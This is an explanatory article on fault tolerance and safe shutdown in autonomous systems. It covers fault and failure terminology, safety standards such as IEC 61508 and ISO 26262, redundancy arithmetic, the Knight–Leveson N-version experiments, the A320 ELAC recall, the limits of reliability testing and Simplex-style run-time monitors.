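# Fault tolerance and safe shutdown in autonomous systems: engineering requirements and their role in law

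## Faults, failures and safe states

Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep delivering correct or acceptable service when something in it has gone wrong. If the system cannot do this, safe shutdown ends its task and brings it to a condition in which the remaining risk is acceptable. Railway signals, chemical plants and aircraft have had both for decades. Autonomous systems are vehicles, robots, aircraft and software agents that act without a person deciding each step. They depend more on fault tolerance and safe shutdown because often nobody is at the controls to notice a problem and take over. Regulators make both a condition of approval for some products, and courts look for them when a product has injured someone.

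Showing that an autonomous system has these properties is still an open problem. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) say this is because developers find it hard to predict what sophisticated reasoning software will do in a complex environment. Most of the vocabulary of faults and failures is older than current autonomous systems but still applies to them.

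### From fault to failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, terms that mean much the same thing in everyday speech. A widely used set of definitions comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which set out a common vocabulary for people working on reliability, safety and security. A failure is an event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, described as "adjudged or hypothesized" because someone has to investigate and decide where the trouble began.

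A warehouse robot, for example, might use a distance sensor to measure the gap ahead as it carries shelves along an aisle. If a solder joint inside the sensor cracks, the sensor might keep sending its last reading, four metres, whatever is in front of it. The cracked joint is the fault. The error is the reading of four metres in the robot's memory when a pallet is one metre away. The failure occurs when the robot drives into the pallet.

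Neither step is inevitable. If the robot is parked four metres from a wall, the frozen reading is correct and the fault stays dormant. Even after an error occurs, the robot may turn into a side aisle before it reaches the pallet, or a second sensor may overrule the first. *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, 2019) describes the same pattern in electronic hardware, where only a fraction of faults become errors and only a fraction of errors become failures. Detection and correction at any level reduce the share that leads to failure. Fault tolerance is designed on the assumption that the joint will crack some day, and aims to prevent the fault from causing a collision.

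The chain also repeats at different scales. For the company that made the sensor, the frozen output is a failure. For the robot's designer, the same event is a fault in one component, and for the warehouse operator, the crashed robot is a fault in a larger logistics system. What counts as a fault therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary, which matters when several companies dispute whose part went wrong.

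How a component fails matters as much as whether it fails. Software can treat a sensor's silence as an alarm, but it gets no warning when a sensor keeps repeating a plausible number. Avižienis and colleagues mention stuck output, as opposed to erratic values, as an example of failing in a controlled way, and preferring stuck output is sensible for some devices. On a moving robot, however, a reading stuck at four metres is worse than obvious noise, which the software could at least reject.

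### Reliability and safety

Reliability, in the same vocabulary, is continuity of correct service, and safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A robot that never leaves its charging bay is safe but provides no service. One that delivers every shelf on time is reliable, but it is dangerous if it travels too fast to brake for a person stepping out of a side aisle.

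Nancy Leveson, an engineer with nearly forty years in system safety, argues in a column for Communications of the ACM that the same reliable device can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. The column's example is a gun fired in an empty desert and then in a crowded shopping mall. Leveson also warns that the way components interact can cause an accident even when every component works perfectly. The guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket was safe in that rocket, but when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, it led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite.

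The two properties can conflict. Each extra condition that makes the warehouse robot stop protects people in the aisle but reduces deliveries, and operators are tempted to switch the protection off if the robot stops too often.

### How far away the safe state is

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann et al., 2021) defines a safe state as one "in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk". The definition does not require the system to be stationary. A mechanical press reaches its safe state by stopping, which it can do in milliseconds, but an aircraft in flight cannot reach a safe state until it gets to a place where it can land.

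The press can therefore be fail-safe, meaning that when a fault occurs it stops performing its function and goes to a safe state. The aircraft has to be fail-operational, meaning that after a fault it keeps performing its function at least until it can reach a safe state. This is harder and more expensive because something else has to do the work of the broken part.

Fail-safe design favours stopping whenever there is doubt. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a 2026 paper on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, gives a strict form of this rule, under which an operation loses its permit if the state of a protection function it requires is uncertain or invalid. A warehouse robot built on this rule would stop if a distance reading stayed exactly constant while its wheels turned, without waiting for proof that the sensor had broken.

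Degraded operation lies between full service and no service. For example, a robot with an unreliable distance sensor might slow to a speed at which its contact bumper alone can prevent injury. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives other examples, such as a smaller workspace, constant human supervision, or disabling whichever skill depends on the lost sensor. The paper adds that a degraded mode needs its own explicit limits, which designers can easily neglect. Without them, the system is still operating normally, only with worse performance.

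Usage of these terms varies. Stolte and colleagues surveyed the automotive literature and found that some authors expect a fail-operational system to carry on at full strength, while others ask only that it keep a core function alive long enough to reach a defined state. They found no established normative definitions and proposed a scheme of their own. Let *f* be a particular combination of faults. The value *o*(*f*) is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state without providing the function, and −1 in every other case. The scheme then compares the performance still available with the nominal performance of a fault-free system:

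- fail-operational: *o*(*f*) = 1, and available performance is at least nominal;
- fail-degraded: *o*(*f*) = 1, and available performance is below nominal;
- fail-safe: *o*(*f*) = 0;
- fail-unsafe: *o*(*f*) = −1.

This is stricter than common usage, in which an aircraft that can only reach the nearest runway after a fault also counts as fail-operational. It is useful mainly because it ties each label to a combination of faults and a level of the system. Stolte and colleagues illustrate this with steer-by-wire, in which two electric motors turn the wheels and no steering column connects them to the driver. If motor A detects a fault and drops to zero torque, that motor is fail-safe. If motor B alone can then supply all the torque the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B can supply only part of it, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If B cannot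 supply even that much, the car has no safe steering, even though motor A shut down safely. A claim that a product "is fail-safe" is therefore incomplete until one knows which faults it covers and what counts as part of the product.

Many autonomous machines fall between the press and the aircraft. In one project that Farrell and colleagues describe, a drone inspects underground mines, out of reach of satellite navigation, and after a failure such as a lost signal it has to retrace its path and land. A walking robot can fall over if it freezes mid-stride. Its fallback is the routine that takes over when normal operation has to end. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) expresses the distance to safety as the probability that the fallback will bring the robot from its current state to a stable stance within a set time, without a fall, a forbidden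 collision or an overextended joint. The state counts as stoppable if that probability reaches a chosen threshold. A robot can be stoppable at one moment and not at the next, so the time to act may come before anything has visibly gone wrong.

Whether a stop is safe also depends on where the vehicle stops. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, describe how a driverless taxi halted on streetcar tracks in San Francisco in September 2022 and delayed 140 passengers for seven minutes. Nobody was hurt, but someone could have been harmed if the taxi had blocked an ambulance instead. Car engineers have a separate term, minimal risk condition, for the stable stop that an automated vehicle tries to reach when it cannot finish its trip. Experts disagree on whether this is the same as a safe state. According to Stolte and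 colleagues, a draft of the standard ISO 21448 equated the two, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguished them. Under that distinction, a car could reach its minimal risk condition and still pose too much risk.

### Four sources of danger

The robot that hits the pallet may do so for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The cracked solder joint is a random hardware fault. Nobody can predict when a particular part will wear out, but engineers can estimate the failure rate across thousands of parts, and they can add a spare.

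A systematic fault is a flaw in the design, the software or the instructions. If the robot's program freezes the distance reading whenever two messages arrive in the same millisecond, every robot of that model has the flaw, and so does a spare computer running the same program. The ILO Encyclopaedia lists typical triggers, including a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition, and incomplete data from sensors or operators. According to the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Overview of IEC 61508 & Functional Safety* (IEC, 2022), designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures, and the growing complexity of systems forced them to attend to systematic ones. The IEC cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. In roughly two thirds of them, the primary cause was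 in place before the system entered service. Specification accounted for 44% of the incidents, design and implementation for 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%. Changes after commissioning accounted for 20%, and operation and maintenance for 15%.

Thirty-four incidents are a small sample, and they come from plants with little autonomy, but Leveson's experience supports the same conclusion. In hundreds of software-related accidents, she has found none in which programmers had wrongly implemented requirements that were correct, complete and safe.

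A third kind of danger can arise without a broken part or a programming mistake. The robot's sensor may work exactly as its maker promised and still miss a pallet wrapped in glossy film, because the film reflects the beam away. The car industry calls this area "safety of the intended functionality". ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the standard ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when the specification is insufficient or when a component performs too poorly for the situation. This category overlaps with systematic faults, since a requirement that the designers forgot to write down is a systematic failure in the IEC's list and an insufficiency of specification under ISO 21448. The category is still useful for machines that depend on cameras and learned perception, because investigators may find no fault in them after a serious accident.

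Deliberate attack is the fourth source. Avižienis and colleagues place it in the same chain as a malicious external fault, which succeeds only if the system already contains a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the attacker in. Someone on the warehouse's wireless network could record the message "four metres" and replay it, which would cause the same error in memory and the same collision as the cracked joint. But failure rates don't predict attacks, because an attacker can choose the worst moment and strike every robot at once.

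### Standards, regulations and liability

Several families of technical standards address these dangers, each for its own kind of system.

| Standard | Kind of system | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry | Random and systematic failures |
| ISO 26262 | Electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles | Hazards from faults |
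| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles with driver assistance or automation | Hazards without a fault |
| ISO 13849 | Control systems of machinery | Parts that perform safety functions |
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installations | Robot design and integration |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, including driverless cars | The safety case, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe |
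| IEEE 7009 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous systems | Fail-safe design |

IEC 61508 is the template for many other safety standards, including ISO 26262. It grades safety functions by integrity level, a measure of how dependable each must be. Its current edition dates from 2010, and voting on a third edition of its first part closed on 13 November 2026. The catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) mentions a clarification on artificial intelligence. The new edition's binding requirements on attacks cover only the analysis of hazards and risks, and it refers readers to separate security standards for the rest. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so a developer who follows both standards still has to look elsewhere for protection against intruders. Warehouse robots in the United States also have their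 own series of standards, R15.08, whose third part appeared in 2026. According to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026), that part covers the duties of companies that use the robots day to day.

A standard of this kind is voluntary. Experts from industry, universities and public bodies write it, and a robot maker can ignore it without breaking the law, though customers may require it in their contracts. A regulation is binding. The maker may not sell the robot, or the operator may not run it, until it meets the requirements, and an authority can impose penalties. A liability rule usually applies after harm has occurred, when an injured worker asks a court to decide who must pay. The three often overlap. A legislature can write a standard into a regulation, or presume that makers who follow the standard comply with the regulation. The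 IEC observes that safety regulators use international standards as a benchmark for "accepted good practice", and a court may treat a departure from one as evidence that the robot was defective. Compliance helps the maker's defence but does not always win the case, since a court can find that a robot met the whole standard and was still less safe than people were entitled to expect.

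## Redundancy and permitted failure rates

For a given hazard, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 limit the rate at which the equipment guarding against it may fail dangerously. Few single components can meet the strictest limits, so designers install two or three so that one can compensate if another fails. How much this lowers the failure rate depends mostly on how likely the copies are to fail from the same cause.

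### From a hazard to a grade

Car engineers begin by listing the ways a function could misbehave and the driving situations in which it might do so. Under ISO 26262, they rate each combination on three scales. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that people may not survive. Exposure, from E0 to E4, measures how often a car is in the situation, and E4 covers situations that take up more than a tenth of its operating time. Controllability, from C0 to C3, rates whether the driver or someone else in danger could still prevent the harm. At least 99% of drivers could do so in class C1, and fewer than 90% could in class C3.

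A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D. The result is the same as adding the digits. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Suppose a fault in the steering turns the wheels at motorway speed. The result could be fatal (S3), cars spend much of their time at such speeds (E4), and few drivers could hold the lane (C3), so the steering has to meet ASIL D. If almost every driver could correct the swerve, the sum would be 8 and the steering would need to meet only ASIL B. That reduction rarely applies to a driverless car, because it has no driver ready to correct the swerve.

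For ASIL D, the standard sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour, averaged over the car's life. Engineers also write this as 10 FIT, or ten failures in a billion hours. At that rate, a million cars each driven 300 hours a year would have about three such failures a year in total.

Two further targets concern how well the design handles its own faults. At least 99% of the failure rate of the safety-related hardware must come from faults that are harmless on their own or that a safety mechanism catches. Of that share, at least 90% must come from faults that cannot stay hidden. The typical hidden fault is a failed backup, because the car drives normally until the main unit fails too.

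Under IEC 61508, the permitted failure rate of a safety function depends on how far it must reduce the risk that would exist without it. If the pressure in a chemical vessel would exceed its limit once in ten years, and the operator can accept a burst once in 5,000 years, the relief system is allowed to fail on at most one demand in 500, which puts it at safety integrity level (SIL) 2. For a function that has to act more than once a year, or continuously, the limit is a failure rate per hour instead.

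| Level | Probability of failure when called on (at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The right-hand column applies to a warehouse robot's obstacle detection. The ASIL D target is on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4, but the two schemes assign grades differently and their levels do not correspond exactly.

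The precision of these figures can mislead. Jenihhin and colleagues separate the objective part of the work from the subjective part. Engineers can measure how often radiation corrupts a chip and trace whether the corrupted value reaches an output. It takes judgement to decide whether that output counts as a dangerous failure, and how dangerous it is, and the procedure leaves engineers some room to argue for a milder classification.

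The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when that judgement is wrong. Its flight-control software included a function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when the wing seemed to meet the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. False readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would recognise and counter it within seconds. That rating made dependence on a single sensor acceptable, so an optimistic estimate of controllability removed the reason to install redundancy. Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors and switches MCAS off when they disagree.

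### Voting and shared causes

Comparing two channels can reveal a fault but can't identify which channel is wrong. That is enough where stopping is safe. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention a Swedish railway system that ran two programs side by side and turned the signals red if their results differed. Similarly, the Airbus A310's slat and flap control system disconnected if two programs disagreed by more than a set amount for long enough, and the crew could still land using backup procedures.

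A function that has to continue needs a third channel, so that two can outvote one. Let *p* be the probability that a single channel fails in a given hour, and suppose that the channels fail independently and the voter itself never fails. Two particular channels fail while the third works with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), and there are three such pairs. All three fail with probability *p*³. The vote therefore goes wrong with probability

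3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³,

which is close to 3*p*² when *p* is small. For *p* = 10⁻⁴ this gives 3×10⁻⁸, more than three thousand times better than one channel. (For *p* above one half, the vote is worse than a single channel. Redundancy cannot rescue poor components.)

Suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once, such as a shared power supply, an overheated cabinet or a bug in a common program. The independent part of each channel's failure probability drops to 0.95×10⁻⁴, and its contribution to the system's failure probability is 3 × (0.95×10⁻⁴)², or about 2.7×10⁻⁸. The common part contributes 0.05 × 10⁻⁴, or 5×10⁻⁶, which is nearly two hundred times larger and makes up almost all of the total. The three channels together are therefore about twenty times less likely to fail than one, instead of three thousand times.

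Adding a fourth and fifth channel would reduce only the independent part, which is already smaller than the common part. To make the common part as small, the designers would have to cut the shared fraction from 5% to about 0.03%. The guidance attached to IEC 61508 contains a checklist for estimating this fraction. It gives points for measures such as separate cable routes and different technologies, and its results range from 0.5% to 10%. In a well-built redundant system, therefore, engineers usually gain more by separating the channels than by adding more of them.

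The shared fraction was 100% for the fault that destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. The rocket carried two inertial reference units, which measure its motion, one active and one as a backup. Both ran the same guidance software, reused from Ariane 4. Ariane 5's horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the 16-bit space that the software reserved for it. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit followed a fraction of a second later for the same reason. The main computer then read diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after ignition. Shutting down a unit and switching to its backup is a sound response when a part wears out, but it could not help here because both units had the same software design fault.

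### Programs that different people write

One remedy for a shared bug is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same task and the programs vote. The arithmetic is the same as for hardware voting, with *p* now the failure probability of one program, and the gain appears only if the programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that condition in 1984 and published the full account in 1986. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, all from one specification of a problem from an aerospace company. Each program used simulated radar echoes to determine whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment, and each had a different set so that the tests would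 not filter out the same mistakes from every program. The researchers ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Students on opposite sides of the country who had never met wrote programs that failed on the same inputs.

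Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a line, handled only one of the two possible angles, zero and 180 degrees. Neither mistake came from the specification. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and one participant with long professional experience shared several faults with others.

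Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a single program failed on average in 0.0007 of cases, and a group of three voting programs in 0.00004. If the programs had failed independently, the group's failure rate would have been about 0.000001. Voting reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 17, which is close to the result in the worked example with 5% of failures shared.

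That reply responds to criticism from Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They objected that the experiment measured a casual classroom process with a six-page specification, too little testing and no required development method. They argued that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own study at UCLA, in which teams wrote six versions in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

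Knight and Leveson replied that this counted the wrong thing, because a voter compares outputs and two different faults can produce wrong outputs on the same input. The UCLA study had not tested for independence. Its specification also ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. Knight and Leveson cited another experiment, led by NASA with Kelly on the team, which used 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 inputs and also rejected independence. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which reports that experiment, gives a reason to expect that software versions will not fail independently. Copies of hardware do so because they wear out physically, but design faults in software do not arise that way.

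One of Joseph's objections was that the experiment counted a failure whenever a majority of programs went wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no usable answer has still failed. They are right about an aircraft that needs continuous control, but the objection deserves more weight than they gave it. A warehouse robot could stop when its programs give three different answers, so the count overstates the danger for a fail-safe machine.

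The two researchers tested short programs, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and warned that the result might not extend to other applications. They did not claim that diverse programs are useless, and in the NASA experiment, three voting programs failed about 30 times less often than a single one. But the evidence shows that the programs' failure rates cannot be multiplied together as though their failures were independent.

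Cost used to limit the technique, because N programs cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with it again now that language models write programs cheaply. Tests are needed to show whether these programs differ enough, because programs from one model, or from several models trained on much the same code, could easily share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

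### When a faulty computer sends conflicting values

Voting also assumes that the channels work from the same input. Suppose three computers, A, B and C, control a drone, and A reads a command and passes it to the other two. If A's output voltage is weak, B may register a 1 where C registers a 0. A component that gives different information to different recipients has a Byzantine fault. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who have to agree on a plan although some are traitors.

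Comparing what they received does not help B and C. B has "climb" from A and a message from C that A sent "descend". B cannot tell whether A sent conflicting values or C is passing on A's value wrongly. B should follow A in case C is faulty, and C should likewise follow A in case B is faulty. So when A is the faulty one, B commands a climb and C commands a descent.

A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each send the value they received from A to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three values it then holds. If A is faulty, the other three hold the same set of values and reach the same decision. If D is faulty, B has the correct value from A directly and again through C, so its majority is correct whatever D sends.

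The argument extends to *f* faulty computers. If 3*f* computers are split into three groups of *f*, the groups reach the same deadlock as A, B and C. The minimum is therefore 3*f* + 1, or four computers to tolerate one such fault and seven to tolerate two. This result assumes that a faulty computer can send any message to any other computer, that messages between working computers arrive intact and on time, and that a recipient cannot prove to a third party what it received. Digital signatures remove the last limitation, so fewer computers suffice. If the channels already share the same inputs, 2*f* + 1 channels are enough for a reliable voter that compares only their outputs.

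Exchanging all these messages takes time and processing power. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) notes that the algorithms require a lot of computation but that some network designs make Byzantine faults less likely.

### The A320 recall

The post mainly discussed an event in which redundancy had not prevented an upset. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 of the 124 people on board had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), a private website that republishes the records of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The dive lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French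 investigators, BEA. It probably happened while control was passing from one of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) to the other, a changeover on which the redundancy depends.

Four weeks later Airbus traced the problem to the ELAC B computer running software version L104. Its bulletin to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), describes this combination as vulnerable to solar flares. Earlier software versions did not have the vulnerability. In the worst case the elevator could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to change the software or the hardware in both computers before the next flight, except for a few permitted flights without passengers to reach a workshop.

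Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported that about 6,000 jets might need the fix. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft and estimated that about 550 of them might need the change, which would take three hours' work per aircraft. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the European emergency order in July 2026, keeps the ban on L104. The headline of FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* states that Airbus had designed the update to protect against loss of control.

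A particle that flips one bit in a computer is a random hardware event, and aircraft designers expect it. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains the usual defences. Memory chips with error-correcting codes repair many flipped bits, though not those inside the processor. In a system with three channels, the two unaffected channels outvote the affected one. Daniels and colleagues added a software defence to the landing-gear system of the Airbus A380 by keeping three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted, so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another.

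Daniels, who helped write the main aviation software standard, suspects that L104 introduced functions that the other channel did not cross-check and that lacked such protection in software. This is a guess, as the article says, and the American investigation was still open when the article appeared in May 2026. The particle's origin is also disputed. Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, told Space.com in *Struck by a cosmic ray* that solar radiation that day was unremarkable and that a cosmic ray from outside the solar system was more likely the cause. If Dyer is right, the same upset could have happened on any day, without a solar storm to give warning.

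The particle strike was a random event, but it probably became dangerous because of a systematic fault. Ladkin found it baffling that the developers had a sound design, developed it further and got it wrong. The particle struck one aircraft, but every aircraft with L104 installed had the same weakness. A failure rate per aircraft does not express the risk of such a shared weakness, which also applies to fleets of robotaxis that run the same software.

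### How much testing can show

A developer can also test a system's failure rate by running it and counting failures, but demonstrating a low rate takes a long test. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, the developer needs a failure-free test long enough that a system failing at rate λ would have had only a 5% chance of passing. Setting e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05 gives *T* = 2.996/λ, or roughly 3/λ.

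Testing a system against the ASIL D figure of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour takes 3×10⁸ hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years. A thousand cars driving day and night would need 34 years. The limit in civil aviation is 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, which takes ten times as long to test. If one failure occurs during the test, the required test time rises from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ, where λ is the permitted failure rate. The calculation also assumes that test conditions match real use and that nobody changes the software. The L104 update shows why the second assumption matters, since years of good service with earlier versions offered no assurance about the new one.

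Hardware engineers partly avoid this problem by estimating the failure rate of each component and combining the rates according to the system's design. To estimate a component's rate, they test thousands of identical units at high temperature or voltage, or count customer returns. This method suits mature parts, but in 2019 Jenihhin and colleagues wrote that engineers only partly understood the effects of hardware faults in the graphics processors and neural-network accelerators used in autonomous machines.

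Software has no component failure rates to combine, because software does not wear out. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistics cannot establish such low failure rates for any software, even fault-tolerant software. To use the voting formula, a developer would have to show that the redundant programs fail independently, which at these rates would take an equally impractical amount of testing. Knight and Leveson tested programs on a million inputs, which they equated to about twenty years of operation. That was enough to disprove independence among programs that failed fairly often, but no experiment of that size could confirm independence at a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

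### Prescribing the process

Standards therefore prescribe how to develop new safety-critical software instead of requiring developers to measure its failure rate, and the prescriptions grow stricter with the grade. IEC 61508 lists techniques for specification, design, coding and testing, and marks each as recommended or highly recommended at each SIL. ISO 26262 does the same by ASIL. The aviation standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure would have only minor effects. At its top level, tests have to show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the code brakes when an object is near *and* the robot is moving, one test has to vary the distance alone and another the motion alone.

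ISO 26262 also lets a developer meet an ASIL D requirement with two redundant parts that each satisfy ASIL B, provided that the parts are sufficiently independent. The developer has to analyse what common causes could make both fail together. For software, nobody can settle this with a measured figure, so reviewers have to judge whether the developer's argument for independence is convincing.

The main criticism is that a good process is only indirect evidence of a good product. Nobody has shown that software developed by the ASIL D methods fails less than once in 10⁸ hours, and by the arithmetic above nobody could show it by testing before release. When a system combines software with hardware that has a calculated failure rate, people may assume that the rate applies to the whole system. A committee of the US National Research Council argued in 2007 that developers should make explicit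 claims about their software and support them with direct evidence, because following a process is not enough.

Leveson's experience with accidents points to a different weakness, which is that a team can follow every prescribed step and still build the wrong system if the requirements are wrong. Learned perception makes this problem worse because nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, and testing every line of a neural network's code reveals little about what the network has learned.

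The case for process rules is mostly practical. Reviews and structured tests find faults, airliners built under such rules have a very good record, and critics have not produced a way to measure failure rates of 10⁻⁸ in advance. The rules work best on software small enough to examine thoroughly. Knight and Leveson expected that few projects could afford to duplicate all their software, and that developers would separate out and protect the most critical functions. Many designers of autonomous machines now do this with a run-time monitor, a small program that can be held to the strictest grade even if the complex software it checks is held to a lower one.

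## Monitors that detect trouble and take over

A run-time monitor watches a complex program while the machine runs and overrides it when the machine is about to cross a safety limit. Run-time monitors build on simpler checks that most autonomous machines still use.

The simplest monitor is a watchdog timer, a hardware counter that counts down to zero and then restarts the computer or cuts power to the motors. Working software resets the counter at regular intervals, so it reaches zero only if the software has hung or fallen behind. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar check for a missing "heartbeat" signal from a component. A watchdog would not catch the warehouse robot's stuck distance reading, because the software would still reset the counter on time.

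A plausibility check compares a reading with what is physically possible. If the robot's top speed is 2 m/s, a wall cannot come three metres closer in a tenth of a second, so the software can reject a reading that jumps that far. It can catch the stuck reading by comparing it with the motion of the wheels. At 2 m/s, a fixed obstacle ahead should come 0.2 m closer every tenth of a second. Comparing two complete channels also reveals errors that look plausible, such as a steady offset of half a metre, unless a common cause has made both channels wrong.

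These checks detect broken parts but not bad decisions. A robot with working computers and correct sensor readings can still drive into a rack if its planning software chooses a bad route.

### The time budget

A check is useful only if it leaves the system time to act. In ISO 26262, the fault-tolerant time interval runs from when a fault occurs to the earliest time it could lead to a hazardous event if no safety mechanism responded. The system has to detect the fault, decide how to respond and complete the response within that interval.

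Suppose a fault in the robot's steering could send it into a worker 400 ms later. The watchdog needs up to 100 ms to detect that the steering software has stopped, the computer takes 50 ms to command a stop, and the brakes take 200 ms to bring the robot to rest. The total is 350 ms, leaving 50 ms to spare. If the watchdog kept tripping when the processor was busy and an engineer lengthened its timeout to 200 ms, the total would rise to 450 ms, and the robot could hit the worker even though the watchdog, computer and brakes all worked as designed.

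When a fault leaves too little time to reach a safe state, ISO 26262 allows emergency operation, a temporary mode that keeps the risk acceptable until the vehicle reaches one. For example, a car that loses one of its two steering motors might steer with the other while driving slowly to the roadside.

More sophisticated checks take up more of the available time. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested monitors for cars whose driving model writes out its reasoning before planning a path. The monitors check whether the reasoning and the path agree, and a new plan arrives every 100 ms. A rule-based monitor took only 2.1 ms per plan but was the least accurate, with an F1 score of 0.38, where 1 would mean it flagged every unsafe case and nothing else. Among the monitors that used an AI model as a judge, one gave more than ten verdicts a second, and slightly fewer when it also considered lanes. But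 that judge ran on a remote server, and a car cannot depend on a network connection for a decision due within 100 ms. The paper suggests that a monitor may not have to check every plan, because successive plans overlap for several seconds. This is reasonable for errors that develop slowly, but a sudden swerve might appear in a plan the monitor skipped.

### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered the Simplex architecture, the standard design for overriding a controller. It has a complex controller that does the job well but nobody can fully verify, a backup controller simple enough to verify, and a monitor that switches between them. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the monitor and backup do not become harder to verify as the complex controller grows, and that developers need not verify them again when they change that controller.

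The monitor cannot simply wait until something is wrong. In an example that Hobbs and colleagues give, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but nothing can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to check whether the backup controller could still rescue the machine. In every cycle it takes the following steps:

1. Read the machine's current state, such as its position and speed, and the command that the complex controller proposes.
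2. Calculate where the machine could be, in the worst case, by the time the backup controller could take effect.
3. Check that the backup controller could bring the machine from there to a safe state without crossing a limit on the way.
4. If it could, pass the command on. If not, switch to the backup controller.

Each command the monitor allows leaves the machine in a state from which the backup controller can keep it safe. If the monitor rejects the next command, the backup can therefore still take over safely. This holds whatever the complex controller proposes, provided that the machine starts in such a state and the monitor's model of its motion is accurate.

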